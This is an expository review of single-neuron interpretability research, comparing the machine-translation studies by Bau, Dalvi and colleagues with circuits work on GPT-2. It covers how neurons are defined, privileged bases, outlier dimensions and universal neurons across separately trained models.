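# Single-neuron analysis in neural machine translation and in transformer circuits research

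## Two lines of research on single neurons

Single-neuron analysis is the study of what in the input makes individual numbers inside a neural network rise or fall, and how altering those numbers changes the output. Two research communities have applied it to language models, largely without working together. Researchers at the Qatar Computing Research Institute (QCRI) and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) started in 2018 with machine translation systems and later studied BERT-type models. A team at OpenAI started in 2020 with an image classifier. Some of its members then moved to Anthropic and, from 2021, applied the same approach to GPT-type language models.

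### Networks, layers and neurons

A neural network turns its input into a vector, or list of numbers, and passes it through a series of layers. A typical layer multiplies the vector by a matrix of learned weights, then applies a simple non-linear function to produce a new vector for the next layer. A neuron is one number in such a vector, and its activation is its value for a given piece of input. Text enters the network as tokens, which may be words, parts of words or single characters.

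The translation systems of the mid-2010s were recurrent, meaning that they read one token at a time and updated the same internal state at every step. Many used the long short-term memory (LSTM) design, which keeps two vectors: a memory cell c and a hidden state h. Karpathy, Johnson and Li (2015), in *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks*, write the update at step t as

cₜ = f ⊙ cₜ₋₁ + i ⊙ g

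hₜ = o ⊙ tanh(cₜ)

where ⊙ means multiplication coordinate by coordinate. The network computes f, i and o, the gates, afresh at each step, and their values lie between 0 and 1. The gate f sets how much of the old memory stays, i sets how much of the new material g enters, and o sets how much of the memory shows in the hidden state. A coordinate whose f stays close to 1 can hold on to its value for a long time, and Karpathy and colleagues found several for which this was almost always so.

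A translation system of this kind joins two recurrent networks. The encoder reads the source sentence and produces one hidden state per word, and the decoder writes the translation word by word. Attention connects the two by giving the decoder a weighted average of all the encoder's states before each output word, with new weights each time. *Analysis Methods in Neural Language Processing* (Belinkov and Glass, 2018) reproduces a picture of such weights in which the phrase "European Economic Area" lines up with its French translation, even though the word order differs in French.

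The transformer, which appeared in 2017, does away with the step-by-step reading. Each token has a running vector, the residual stream, and every layer reads from that vector and adds its result to it. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024) describes the two parts of a typical layer. An attention block moves information between tokens, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), or feed-forward layer, works on each token separately. The feed-forward layer expands the vector into a longer one, applies a non-linear function to every coordinate, and shrinks the result back to the original length. BERT and GPT are both transformers. BERT learns to fill in missing words from the text on both sides, while GPT learns to predict the next token from the preceding text alone.

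### Probes, ablation and BLEU

Most early work on what language networks contain used probes. Belinkov and Glass describe how researchers freeze a trained model, run it over text that carries linguistic labels, record the activations, and train a simple classifier to predict the labels from them. If the classifier does well on new text, the activations contain the information, but the network may not use it. Belinkov and Glass cite a 2017 study by Vanmassenhove and colleagues in which a classifier could correctly predict the tense from a translation system's sentence vectors about 90% of the time, while the system's own translations had the correct tense only 79% of the time.

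Ablation, or erasure, directly tests whether a network uses a neuron. The researcher replaces the neuron's activation, usually with zero, and runs the network again. Translation researchers usually measure the effect with BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for how closely a machine translation matches reference translations. If BLEU falls sharply, the system depended on that neuron, regardless of what the neuron represents.

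### One unit or many

A network that tracks whether the current word is inside a quotation might use a single unit to do so, which is a localist representation. Or it might use a pattern across hundreds of units, each of which also helps to encode other things, which is a distributed representation. Cognitive scientists argued about this distinction long before neural translation systems existed. Bau, Belinkov and colleagues (2018) present their work in *Identifying and Controlling Important Neurons in Neural Machine Translation* as a contribution to that debate.

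Early neural networks were small enough for researchers to inspect directly. In 1986, Rumelhart and McClelland built a network that learned English past tenses, and they also analysed a scaled-down version with 8 input units and 8 output units, small enough to describe exhaustively. A few years later, Elman trained recurrent networks on artificial sentences and studied how their hidden units tracked grammatical relations such as agreement. Mueller and colleagues suggest that the 1986 paper on backpropagation, the standard method for training networks, was arguably the first mechanistic interpretability study, because it involved inspecting every activation and weight. The networks of the 2010s were too large to inspect this way by hand, so researchers looked for single units that stood out.

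Karpathy and colleagues trained models to predict text one character at a time, on Tolstoy's *War and Peace* (about 3.3 million characters) and the Linux kernel's source code (about 6.2 million). They then coloured passages by the value of one LSTM memory cell. One cell started high at the beginning of a line and decayed with each character until the next line break, in effect counting the line's length. Other cells switched on inside quotation marks, comments, or the parentheses after an "if", and another rose with the code's indentation depth. The quotation cell stayed on through a quotation of about 230 characters, although training had passed error signals back over only 100 characters at a time. Karpathy and colleagues suspect that such cells form on short stretches and then generalise to longer ones.

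These pictures are striking, but they were selected. The paper gives no count of readable cells, so a reader cannot tell whether they were common or rare. Karpathy and colleagues also didn't switch off any of the cells. They did show that the LSTM beat a model with a fixed memory of 20 characters specifically on characters that need a long memory, such as closing brackets and line breaks. This is good evidence that the network as a whole keeps track of these things, but weaker evidence that the cells in the pictures do the tracking.

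In 2016, Shi and colleagues found neurons in translation systems that tracked length. Bau and colleagues also describe the result as neurons tracking a word's position in the sentence. It makes sense for a translation system to store this information, since it has to determine when to end its output.

The best-known finding of the period came from Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017), in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*. They trained a variant of the LSTM with 4,096 units on more than 82 million Amazon product reviews, again one character (strictly, one byte) at a time, without sentiment labels. They then trained a linear classifier on the model's memory cells to predict sentiment, using a penalty that pushes most of the classifier's weights towards zero, and a single unit stood out. On film reviews from the website IMDB, the unit's values formed two clearly separate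 peaks, one for positive reviews and one for negative. A threshold on this unit alone classified 92.30% of the reviews correctly, compared with 92.88% for all 4,096 units together and 94.09% for the best method of the time.

Radford and colleagues also held the unit at +1 or −1 while the model generated new reviews. Random samples were favourable or unfavourable to match, though the unfavourable ones sometimes contained a positive sentence. This is much stronger evidence than coloured text, because changing the unit changed the output. However, the model was trained only on product reviews, so tracking sentiment is presumably more useful to it than to most models. The narrow gap in performance between one unit and all 4,096 also shows where this model represents sentiment, but not what the other 4,095 units do.

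### The translation group

By 2018, researchers knew of a few famous neurons but had no systematic way to find more. Bau and colleagues remark in their paper that hardly anyone had looked at individual neurons in translation. In computer vision, some researchers had found meaningful units, while others doubted that single units mattered much. Anthony Bau, Yonatan Belinkov and James Glass at MIT and Hassan Sajjad, Nadir Durrani and Fahim Dalvi at QCRI set out to rank every neuron in a translation encoder by importance. They asked how much good translations depend on single neurons, whether those neurons hold linguistic information that a person can recognise, and whether changing them could steer the translation.

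The same six people wrote a companion paper that year, *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?* (Dalvi, Durrani and colleagues, 2018). They used labelled text to find the neurons most relevant to a given linguistic property in both translation models and language models. They wanted to know how localised or distributed each property is, and whether some neurons serve only one property. Both papers were a reaction to the probing work of the preceding years, much of it by members of the same group, which had examined what a whole vector contains but not its individual coordinates.

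*Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models*, a later survey by Sajjad, Durrani and Dalvi (2021), shows the group's interests most clearly. They look for neurons that have learned concepts, meaning groups of words that share a linguistic property, such as words ending in "-ed", gerunds, or names of cities. They ask which concepts neurons learn, whether particular neurons specialise, and how much knowledge the network stores redundantly. Their reasons are partly practical, since someone who knows which neurons matter for a prediction might correct a bias or shrink a model by removing the neurons that do little.

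### The circuits programme

Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, came to single neurons from a different direction. They worked at OpenAI on InceptionV1, a network that classifies photographs, and they proposed to treat it as a biologist treats an organism, by spending thousands of hours on its individual neurons and the weights between them. Their essay puts forward three claims, which they themselves label speculative:

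- **Features.** Features are the fundamental unit of neural networks, and they correspond to directions, that is, to weighted combinations of the neurons in a layer.
- **Circuits.** Weights connect features into circuits, which researchers can study and understand.
- **Universality.** Analogous features and circuits form across different models and tasks.

In this vocabulary, a feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as a curve at a certain angle. The claim about features treats directions as the basic unit, and a single neuron is only the simplest kind of direction. Olah and colleagues often found it most convenient to talk about single neurons, and their main examples are neurons, but the claim could still be true even if most neurons could not be interpreted.

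Olah and colleagues' best evidence concerns neurons that detect curves. They optimised images to excite these neurons and got curves. They checked which photographs excited the neurons most, drew artificial curves at many angles, and rotated images until one detector stopped responding and its neighbour started. They also examined the weights and found that a curve detector takes input from simpler curve detectors in the layer before, with positive weights arranged along the shape of the curve. Finally, they set the weights of a replacement circuit by hand, and it behaved much like the original. At the time, no one in language research had tested a neuron this thoroughly.

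Olah and colleagues call a neuron polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated features. One such neuron responded to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. They also found a car detector that occupied a single neuron in one layer but was spread in the next layer across several neurons that mostly detected dogs. They called this superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. Their evidence for universality was limited to curve detectors and one other low-level feature that recurred in several vision networks, and they described it as anecdotal.

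### Why the two communities hardly met

The two programmes had more in common than researchers in either seem to have noticed. Bau and colleagues built their method on the hypothesis that separately trained translation models develop similar important neurons. They presented this version of the universality claim, with experiments, two years before the circuits researchers presented theirs. Both papers cite Karpathy and colleagues as a precedent.

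Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, attribute the separation to a historical accident. They argue that in 2020, "machine learning" in practice meant image classification, and interpretability mostly meant saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that matter to a prediction. Papers at ICML, a leading machine learning conference, referred to the main computer vision conference more than three times as often as to any Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) conference. Chris Olah coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" to distinguish his work from saliency maps. This was a real departure for vision research, but language researchers had already been studying neurons, attention and internal representations for years, and had run a popular workshop on the subject, BlackboxNLP, since 2018.

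When the circuits researchers turned to language in 2021, they did not join that community. Many of the newcomers who followed them came from outside language processing, or even outside machine learning, and often entered the field because of arguments that language models might threaten human existence. Until mid-2023 they shared most of their results on blogs, forums and chat servers or at invitation-only workshops, and some argued against publishing at all, for fear of speeding up dangerous capabilities. Language researchers who read conference proceedings could easily miss this work. Belinkov, of the translation group, complained in 2023 that one much-noticed paper ignored "a large body of work on these topics" from the previous five years.

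Saphra and Wiegreffe conclude that, in language research, the two sides differ much more in culture than in method. Their own earlier papers belong to the language-processing tradition, so they are not neutral, but the overlap in methods they document is hard to dispute. Some of the difference is more than cultural, though. Dalvi and colleagues started with a property that linguists had already named and searched for the neurons that carry it, while Olah and colleagues started with a neuron and tried to work out what it does. The second approach could therefore find features nobody had thought to look for, such as neurons that respond to fine detail on one side of an image patch and blur on the other. The communities also came to use the word "neuron" differently. It usually means a coordinate of a layer's output vector in the translation and BERT studies, and a unit inside the feed-forward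 layer in circuits research on transformers.

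## What counts as a neuron

Some researchers call any number in a network's internal state a neuron, but most studies single out one particular set of numbers.

### Where each neuron sits

Bau and colleagues trained translation systems with two-layer LSTM encoders and analysed only the upper layer. Their neuron is one coordinate i of the hidden state that the encoder produces for the t-th word:

hₜ[i] = oₜ[i] · tanh(cₜ[i])

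In an LSTM, tanh maps the memory cell's value into the range from −1 to 1, and the output gate then scales the result. Karpathy et al. and Radford et al. studied the memory cells, before the output gate, so even the early LSTM studies did not all examine the same values.

In *Analyzing Redundancy in Pretrained Transformer Models* (2020), Dalvi, Sajjad and colleagues count each coordinate of the vector that a BERT layer outputs for a word as a neuron. "Hidden-state dimension" is a clearer name. They read the vector after the embedding layer, which turns tokens into vectors, and after each of the 12 transformer layers. Because each layer adds its result to a running vector, these are the same coordinates read 13 times as their values change.

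Circuits researchers look inside the feed-forward layer. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, write it as

MLP(x) = W_out σ(W_in x + b_in) + b_out

MLP neuron j is coordinate j of σ(W_in x + b_in), read after σ and before W_out. Here x is the residual stream for one token after normalisation, W_in is the matrix that expands it, and σ is the non-linear function. In GPT-2, σ is GeLU, which leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and pushes large negative ones to almost zero. Row j of W_in determines which inputs activate the neuron, and column j of W_out determines what the neuron adds to the residual stream.

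| Study | Model | Neuron | Per layer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bau and colleagues | LSTM encoder, top layer | coordinate of hₜ | 500 | 500 |
| Dalvi and colleagues | BERT-base | coordinate of a layer's output | 768 | 9,984 |
| Gurnee and colleagues | GPT2-medium | coordinate of σ(W_in x + b_in) | 4,096 | 98,304 |

The totals are a poor measure of the models' relative size. The figure of 9,984 for BERT-base leaves out the 36,864 MLP neurons in its feed-forward layers, and the figure for GPT2-medium leaves out the 1,024 coordinates of its residual stream.

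Usage has still not settled. He, Noci and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Transformer Training*, still use "neuron" for a coordinate of the residual stream. Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, explicitly reject this usage. They reserve the word for values read just after an elementwise nonlinearity, a function like σ that acts on each coordinate separately, because of an argument about which axes in a network there is reason to consider meaningful.

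### The rotation argument

A vector's coordinates depend on the axes, or basis, that one uses to describe it. A basis is privileged if the architecture treats its axes differently from other possible axes. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, explain why circuits researchers usually assume that the residual stream has no such basis. Every layer reads the stream through a weight matrix and writes to it through another. Suppose that someone rotates the stream by a matrix R, multiplies every writing matrix by R as well, and multiplies every reading matrix by the reverse rotation Rᵀ. The rotations cancel:

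(W_in Rᵀ)(R x) = W_in x

Each layer then receives exactly what it received before, and the network computes the same function.

A two-dimensional example shows the consequence. Suppose the first coordinate of the stream records whether a noun is plural, so that a plural noun gives x = (5, 0). A neuron in the next layer with input weights (2, 1) gets 2 × 5 + 1 × 0 = 10. Rotating both the stream and the weights by about 53 degrees turns any (a, b) into (0.6a − 0.8b, 0.8a + 0.6b). The stream becomes (3, 4), the weights become (0.4, 2.2), and the neuron still gets 0.4 × 3 + 2.2 × 4 = 10. The network behaves exactly as before, but the information about plurality is now spread across both coordinates. The architecture gives no reason to expect the first arrangement over the second.

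Applying this rotation just before an elementwise nonlinearity can change what the network computes, even if the rotation is reversed afterward. Suppose two MLP neurons have the values (5, −5) just before ReLU, a simpler relative of GeLU that replaces negative numbers with zero. Without the rotation, ReLU turns them into (5, 0). With it, (5, −5) becomes (7, 1), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (5, −5) instead of (5, 0).

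Circuits researchers think individual MLP neurons are more likely to be meaningful, though this isn't guaranteed. Gurnee and colleagues (2023) explain that each neuron has its own nonlinearity, so features on separate neurons can vary independently, while features that share a neuron may interfere with each other. They also tested the idea on two-word phrases such as "social security". Classifiers that used a single MLP neuron recognised the phrases better than classifiers that used a single random mixture of the same layer's neurons. The neuron axes therefore carry something that random axes lack, at least on this fairly easy task.

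The LSTM neurons in the translation work pass the same test, because tanh and the output gate act on each coordinate separately. A gate of (1, 0) would turn (5, −5) into (5, 0), as ReLU does. Near zero, tanh is almost a straight line and does little to single out a basis, but the gates still multiply each coordinate by its own factor. The 500 neurons of Bau and colleagues therefore have a privileged basis in the sense that circuits researchers later required. It is doubtful whether BERT's hidden-state dimensions do, because they come out of a matrix multiplication, an addition and a normalisation step.

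### Outlier dimensions

If the rotation argument settled the matter, BERT's 768 output coordinates would be roughly interchangeable. They aren't. Kovaleva, Kulshreshtha and colleagues (2021), in *BERT Busters*, examined layer normalisation (LayerNorm), the last operation in each BERT layer. LayerNorm subtracts the mean of a vector's coordinates and divides by their standard deviation. It then multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain γ and adds a learned bias β:

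y = γ ⊙ x̂ + β

where x̂ is the normalised vector. Kovaleva and colleagues looked for positions where both the gain and the bias lay at least three standard deviations from the average in at least half of the layers. BERT-base has two such outlier dimensions, numbers 308 and 381.

They then set the gain and bias at both positions to zero in all 12 layers, changing 48 of the model's roughly 110 million parameters. BERT's loss at filling in missing words rose from 2.30 to 4.53, while zeroing random pairs of other dimensions gave an average loss of 2.31. On a task that rates how similar two sentences are, a fine-tuned BERT lost 44.1 of its 88.8 points. But when they disabled the pair before fine-tuning, no task's score fell by more than 2.9 points, so further training could largely make up for the damage.

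LayerNorm's gain is one way BERT departs from the rotation argument in theory. It scales each axis by its own factor, so rotating BERT would require replacing the gain with a full matrix. GPT-type models usually normalise only the copy of the stream that a layer reads, so the gain can be merged into the reading matrix, which mostly removes the problem. But Kovaleva and colleagues found a similar effect in GPT-2, so the gain cannot be the whole explanation.

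Elhage and colleagues looked for the cause, starting from Tim Dettmers's finding that some coordinates in large transformers have values up to 20 times larger than any other. If the axes were arbitrary, a large feature should spread over all d coordinates and contribute only about 1/√d of its size to each.

They measured kurtosis, which is high when a few values are far larger than the rest. If features point in random directions, the coordinates of a token's vector should follow a bell curve, which has a kurtosis of 3. In a 200-million-parameter model with 1,280 coordinates, the kurtosis was far above 3. When they randomly rotated the same vectors, it fell to almost exactly 3, so the extreme values depended on the standard axes.

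They then ruled out two obvious causes. The outliers remained when they used a version of LayerNorm that treats all axes alike. Rounding errors were also possible, because a computer loses precision when it adds numbers of very different sizes, but a randomly rotated copy of the trained model performed almost exactly as well as the original. When they inserted a different random rotation at every point where a layer reads from or writes to the stream, the model trained as well as before and the outliers almost disappeared. This suggests that outliers build up when all the layers share the same axes.

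The remaining possible cause was Adam, the standard procedure for adjusting weights during training. Adam scales each weight's update by a running measure of that weight's own gradients, so it depends on the axes in which the network stores its weights. The rotation argument doesn't account for this dependence, because it shows only that many different networks compute the same function, not that training is equally likely to produce each of them.

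Elhage and colleagues did not claim to have proved Adam responsible. Caples and Neuhaus tested this in a follow-up forum post, *Adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*. They trained the same 12-million-parameter model once with Adam and once with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which does not scale updates separately for each weight. Excess kurtosis, meaning kurtosis minus 3, passed 100 with Adam and stayed near 0 with SGD. They call this conclusive, which seems too strong for one very small model trained on children's stories.

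He and colleagues worked with models of up to 7 billion parameters, and their results suggest that Adam is only part of the cause. They used a different kurtosis measure, which equals 1 when all coordinates are of similar size. In a 125-million-parameter model, they replaced a variant of Adam with SOAP, which applies the same kind of scaling along rotated axes, and average kurtosis fell from 61.4 to 5.1. In the 7-billion-parameter model, they kept Adam but removed the normalisation layers, with other changes to keep training stable, and kurtosis fell from over 600 to under 10. Outliers appeared with every type of normalisation they tried, including one with no learned gain. They suggest that extreme outliers come from normalisation and Adam-type scaling acting together.

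A newer training recipe, which combines the Muon optimiser with a normalisation that has one gain for all axes, fits that view. According to the survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), a 1.4-billion-parameter model trained this way had no extreme outliers after a trillion tokens, but Muon alone was not enough to prevent them.

### What the outliers do

Most large models still have outlier dimensions. Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks*, found them in Qwen3, GPT-OSS and DeepSeek-V3, at fixed positions and for most tokens regardless of the input. They argue that these dimensions control the scale of the others. Modern models often use RMSNorm, which divides a vector by the root mean square of its coordinates. It leaves (1, 1, 1, 1) unchanged but turns (1, 1, 1, 100) into roughly (0.02, 0.02, 0.02, 2), so a single huge coordinate shrinks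 all the others. The learned gain at an outlier position is often tiny, such as 0.006 against an average of about 1, so little of the huge value itself remains.

Their training experiments support this. Capping activations at 100 in a standard 2-billion-parameter model made training break down. Adding a small learned gate after each normalisation, which can scale down the output directly, reduced the largest activations from about 2,800 to 430 and slightly improved the loss. The outliers seem to be a workaround for the standard architecture's lack of a direct way to scale down these outputs.

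Outlier dimensions appear to have a different function in the last layer. *Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic* (2025) attributes them to a default preference for frequent words, which the other dimensions can override when a rarer word fits. Most of these dimensions are not outliers in earlier layers.

Neither function makes an outlier dimension a detector of a linguistic property. In BERT, Kovaleva and colleagues found abnormally large values at the outlier positions for up to 95% of tokens, so a large value there reveals little about any particular token. An outlier's position also seems to be an accident of training, since the Google and Hugging Face releases of BERT-base have outliers in different positions.

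The outliers show that the residual stream's axes are not arbitrary in practice, but they provide much less evidence about BERT's other 766 dimensions. A few extreme coordinates are enough to produce a high kurtosis, so the tests cannot determine whether the other dimensions also tend to line up with features.

### Comparing results across definitions

When a hidden-state dimension responds to several unrelated things, arbitrary axes are enough to explain it. Gurnee and colleagues point out in the 2023 paper that one would expect this even in a network with room for a separate direction for every feature. Arbitrary axes are a much less convincing explanation when an MLP neuron responds this way, so its behaviour needs another.

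Whether a property looks focused or distributed also depends on where one measures it. Suppose the neuron in the two-dimensional example, with its activation of 10, writes to the stream along (0, 1). It adds (0, 10), which changes one coordinate. In the rotated version of the same network, it adds (−8, 6), which changes both. In a real transformer, a column of W_out usually has non-zero entries at every position, so a property that depends on one MLP neuron can appear spread across hundreds of hidden-state dimensions. A property that appears in one dimension can also depend on many MLP neurons that each add a little to that dimension.

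A finding about BERT's output coordinates neither confirms nor refutes a finding about MLP neurons, even within the same model. The LSTM results are more comparable to the MLP results because both kinds of neuron have a privileged basis. However, the 500 LSTM coordinates are all the decoder receives about a word, whereas an MLP neuron is one of thousands that add to a shared residual stream.

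## Finding neurons that recur in separately trained models

Researchers in both fields have looked for important neurons by training several networks separately and checking which neurons have counterparts in the others. Much of what a single training run produces is accidental, so a neuron that recurs is more likely to do something the task requires. The method needs no labelled text, and it can find neurons that nobody would have thought to look for, such as one in a translation model that responds to numbers only at the start of a sentence.

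### Matching neurons by their activations

The neurons in a layer have no natural order. Anyone can swap two of them, along with their weights, and the network will still compute the same function. Neuron 12 in one trained network therefore has no reason to resemble neuron 12 in another. Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015), in *Convergent Learning*, got round this problem by comparing activations. They trained four image classifiers of the same design from different random starting weights and showed all four the same images. For every pair of units in the same layer of two networks, they calculated the Pearson correlation

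ρ(x, y) = E[(x − μₓ)(y − μᵧ)] / (σₓ σᵧ)

where x and y are the two units' activations, μ and σ are their means and standard deviations, and E is an average over the inputs. The result lies between −1 and 1. It is close to 1 when two units rise and fall together, even if one of them has much larger values than the other.

Li and colleagues then matched each unit with its most correlated unit in the other network. The four networks were almost equally accurate (58.65% to 58.84%), but in the first layer, the best matches had correlations near 1 and the worst had correlations of about 0.3. Some features seemed to exist in one network but not in another.

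Networks may also use different numbers of units for the same feature. Li and colleagues give the hypothetical example of one network that represents human faces with six units and another that uses five. Both can represent the same variety of faces, but their units can't all be matched one-to-one. They conclude that separately trained networks share many low-dimensional subspaces, but that the units' axes within those subspaces differ between networks.

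### Four rankings of translation neurons

Bau and colleagues applied this idea to translation by training 18 models on United Nations documents. Fifteen translated from English into Arabic, Chinese, French, Russian or Spanish, with three models per language. The other three were auto-encoders, which reproduced the English input. Each of the three models for a language learned from a different set of 500,000 sentences. Bau and colleagues then ran all 18 encoders on the same test text and ranked each model's 500 neurons in four ways.

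Two of the rankings start from a neuron's best match in each other model. For neuron i and another model m, this is

r(i, m) = max over j of |ρ(i, j)|

where j runs over all the neurons of model m. The two scores are then

MaxCorr(i) = max over m of r(i, m)

MinCorr(i) = min over m of r(i, m)

A neuron gets a high MaxCorr score if it has a close counterpart in at least one other model, and a high MinCorr score only if it has a reasonably close counterpart in every other model.

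The third ranking, LinReg, uses linear regression to predict the neuron from all 500 neurons of another model at once. If xᵢ is the neuron's activation on a word and y is the other model's vector for that word, the score is the smallest achievable mean squared error,

LinReg(i) = min over w and b of E[(xᵢ − w · y − b)²]

and neurons with the lowest error come first. This can find a neuron whose information the other model spreads over many neurons. Unlike correlation, though, squared error depends on scale, so a neuron that barely varies can get a low error without sharing much with anything, unless one first rescales the activations.

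The last ranking uses singular vector canonical correlation analysis (SVCCA). For each model, Bau and colleagues kept enough directions to account for 99% of the variance in its activations. For each pair of models, they then looked for a direction u in one and a direction v in the other that maximise

ρ(u · x, v · y)

and went on to find further pairs of directions, each uncorrelated with those already found. SVCCA therefore ranks directions rather than neurons.

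The rankings differ in how much they depend on the neuron axes. Rotating the other model's vectors would not change the regression error, because the regression would learn rotated weights, and rotating either model's vectors would not change the SVCCA correlations. Only MaxCorr and MinCorr compare individual neurons between models, so only they test whether individual neurons recur.

The top neurons in each ranking also encode different information. For the top ten in each ranking of an English-Spanish model, Bau and colleagues measured how much of the variance in activation came from a word's position in the sentence and how much from its identity. Position explained more than 60% of the variance for eight of MinCorr's top ten neurons. Word identity explained more than 80% for seven of LinReg's top ten, and at least 55% for nine of the top ten SVCCA directions. Bau and colleagues suggest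 that position is simple enough for an encoder to store in a few neurons, while a word carries many kinds of information and needs more of them. Position is also the same for every model given the same sentence, whatever the target language, so it is easy for all of them to share.

MaxCorr's top ten neurons were more mixed, and MaxCorr was the best ranking for finding neurons with a grammatical role. The neuron that best marked noun phrases in one English-Spanish model ranked 8th by MaxCorr, but 54th by MinCorr and 57th by LinReg. A neuron for a property that only some of the models represent in a single neuron can still rank high by MaxCorr, but its MinCorr score will be low if even one model has no good counterpart.

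A neuron for verb tense in an English-Arabic model shows how far a counterpart can differ between models. Its best matches had these correlations:

| Target language | Best match in each model |
|---|---|
| Arabic | 0.66, 0.57 |
| Spanish | 0.56, 0.36, 0.22 |
| French | −0.69, −0.58, −0.48 |
| Russian | −0.50, −0.39, −0.29 |
| Chinese | −0.51, −0.30, −0.18 |
| English (auto-encoder) | −0.33, −0.19, −0.03 |

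All the matching neurons in the translation models, even those with low correlations, were among their model's five best predictors of tense. The auto-encoders had the weakest matches overall, which suggests that models develop a tense neuron because they have to translate, not merely because they read English. Correlations were somewhat lower for Chinese, which Bau and colleagues think may be because Chinese verbs do not mark tense explicitly.

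To check that the highly ranked neurons matter, Bau and colleagues erased neurons from the top or bottom of each ranking. BLEU fell much further when they started from the top.

Dalvi and colleagues used a similar score in the companion paper. They divided the training data for each language pair into three equal parts and trained one model on each, with different starting weights but otherwise identical settings. They did the same for language models. A neuron's score was its highest correlation with any neuron in either of the other two models, which is MaxCorr without the absolute value.

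They also asked whether several models are necessary, since training three translation systems takes a lot of computation and a neuron's variance or typical distance from its mean within one model might be enough to identify important neurons. Rankings by these two statistics each shared less than 10% of their top 50 neurons, or at most four, with the cross-model ranking. Two random lists of 50 from about 2,000 neurons would share about one on average. Erasing neurons in the order of the single-model rankings also damaged translations less than following the cross-model ranking. Comparing models therefore provides information that these simple statistics miss, although a better single-model statistic might do as well.

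### Excess correlation in GPT-2

Gurnee and colleagues (2024) studied how many MLP neurons recur across five GPT2-medium models with the same design and training data but different random seeds, which determine a model's starting weights. They recorded activations on 100 million tokens and compared every neuron in one model with every neuron in the other four, across all layers. With 98,304 neurons per model, this comes to almost 39 billion pairs.

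With so many correlations, the highest could be fairly large even if a neuron had no real counterpart. Gurnee and colleagues therefore repeated the search after multiplying each layer's activations in the other models by a random matrix, which approximately rotates them. Each coordinate of the result is a random mixture of that layer's neurons. If a neuron matches these mixtures as well as it matches the real neurons, the other model contains similar information but no similar neuron.

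The neuron's excess correlation is the difference between the two best matches, averaged over the other models:

excess(i) = mean over m of [max over j of ρ(i, j) − max over k of ρ(i, k)]

Here j runs over the real neurons of model m and k over the coordinates of its rotated layers. Gurnee and colleagues call a neuron universal if its excess correlation is above 0.5.

The following numbers are invented to show how the scores work for one neuron in model a:

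| Other model | Highest correlation | Most negative correlation | Highest after rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| b | 0.82 | −0.31 | 0.20 |
| c | 0.76 | −0.28 | 0.18 |
| d | 0.70 | −0.90 | 0.22 |
| e | 0.80 | −0.25 | 0.20 |

The highest correlations average 0.77 and the rotated ones average 0.20. The excess correlation is 0.77 − 0.20 = 0.57, so the neuron counts as universal. Bau and colleagues' scores ignore signs, so the best match in model d would be 0.90. This would give the neuron a MaxCorr of 0.90 and a MinCorr of 0.76. Its place in the list would depend on how the other neurons scored.

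In GPT2-medium, 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons passed the threshold. The paper gives this share as 1.23%, but the counts give 1.27%. The share was 1.26% in Pythia-160M, a model from another family, and 4.16% in GPT2-small.

Gurnee and colleagues suggest that larger models may have a smaller share of universal neurons, but they leave the question open. Their results give this explanation only weak support. Pythia-160M is much closer in size to GPT2-small (about 124 million parameters) than to GPT2-medium (about 355 million), yet its share of universal neurons is almost the same as GPT2-medium's. GPT2-small also has more neurons with similar weights, so something else about that model may be unusual.

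Neurons that matched well in one of the GPT2-medium models usually matched well in all of them. The correlation of a neuron's best match differed between the most and least favourable models by an average of 0.049 for all neurons and 0.105 for universal ones. For the tense neuron in the translation study, the difference was 0.66, ignoring signs. MaxCorr and MinCorr would therefore produce much more similar rankings for these GPT-2 models than for the translation models. The matches also tended to lie at similar depths in the two networks, although the search allowed any layer.

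Just before the non-linear function, the universal neurons' values were usually negative and occasionally very high, as one would expect of neurons that each respond to a single, fairly rare feature. The values of most other neurons followed something close to a bell curve, as they would if many influences were adding up. These distributions fit Gurnee and colleagues' initial hypothesis that universal neurons are more likely to be monosemantic, meaning that they respond to only one feature. Many of the universal neurons also had a clear interpretation.

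In circuits research, Gurnee and colleagues describe their experiment as inspired by earlier work on common neurons by Li and colleagues and by Bau and colleagues. They also cite Bau and colleagues for the view that what models have in common is likely to be more fundamental. Bau and colleagues had in turn credited Li and colleagues. The two communities' agreement on how to look for important neurons is therefore not independent support for the method, although the GPT-2 measurements are new evidence.

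### When universal neurons appear in training

Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, followed the neurons over time. They took five GPT-2 small models at 100,000, 200,000 and 300,000 training steps, a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through training. They calculated excess correlations from 5 million tokens at each point and tried three thresholds. These are the average percentages of universal neurons:

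| Training steps | Threshold 0.4 | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 9.58% | 4.74% | 2.00% |
| 200,000 | 10.99% | 5.56% | 2.35% |
| 300,000 | 11.33% | 5.71% | 2.41% |

At every threshold, the share of universal neurons at the earliest checkpoint was more than four fifths of its final value. Universal neurons therefore appear early, but the study can't show how early, because most of the increase happened before its first measurement.

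To measure persistence, Nandan and colleagues calculated the probability that a neuron universal at one checkpoint is also universal at a later one. This probability was more than 80% overall, consistently above 90% in the last two of the model's twelve layers, and lowest in layers 2 to 5. It would be under 6% if universality were reassigned at random between checkpoints. A neuron could stay universal while changing what it responds to, if its counterparts in the other models changed in the same way, but that seems unlikely to happen often.

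The 5.71% at 300,000 steps and Gurnee and colleagues' 4.16% for GPT2-small come from different calculations, so they don't conflict, and the gap between them doesn't show that the share falls late in training. Gurnee and colleagues averaged a neuron's excess correlation over four other models before applying the threshold, while Nandan and colleagues applied it to each pair of models separately and averaged the resulting percentages. A neuron with excess correlations of 0.6, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.3 averages 0.475, so it fails the 2024 test but counts as universal in two of the four pairs in the 2025 study.
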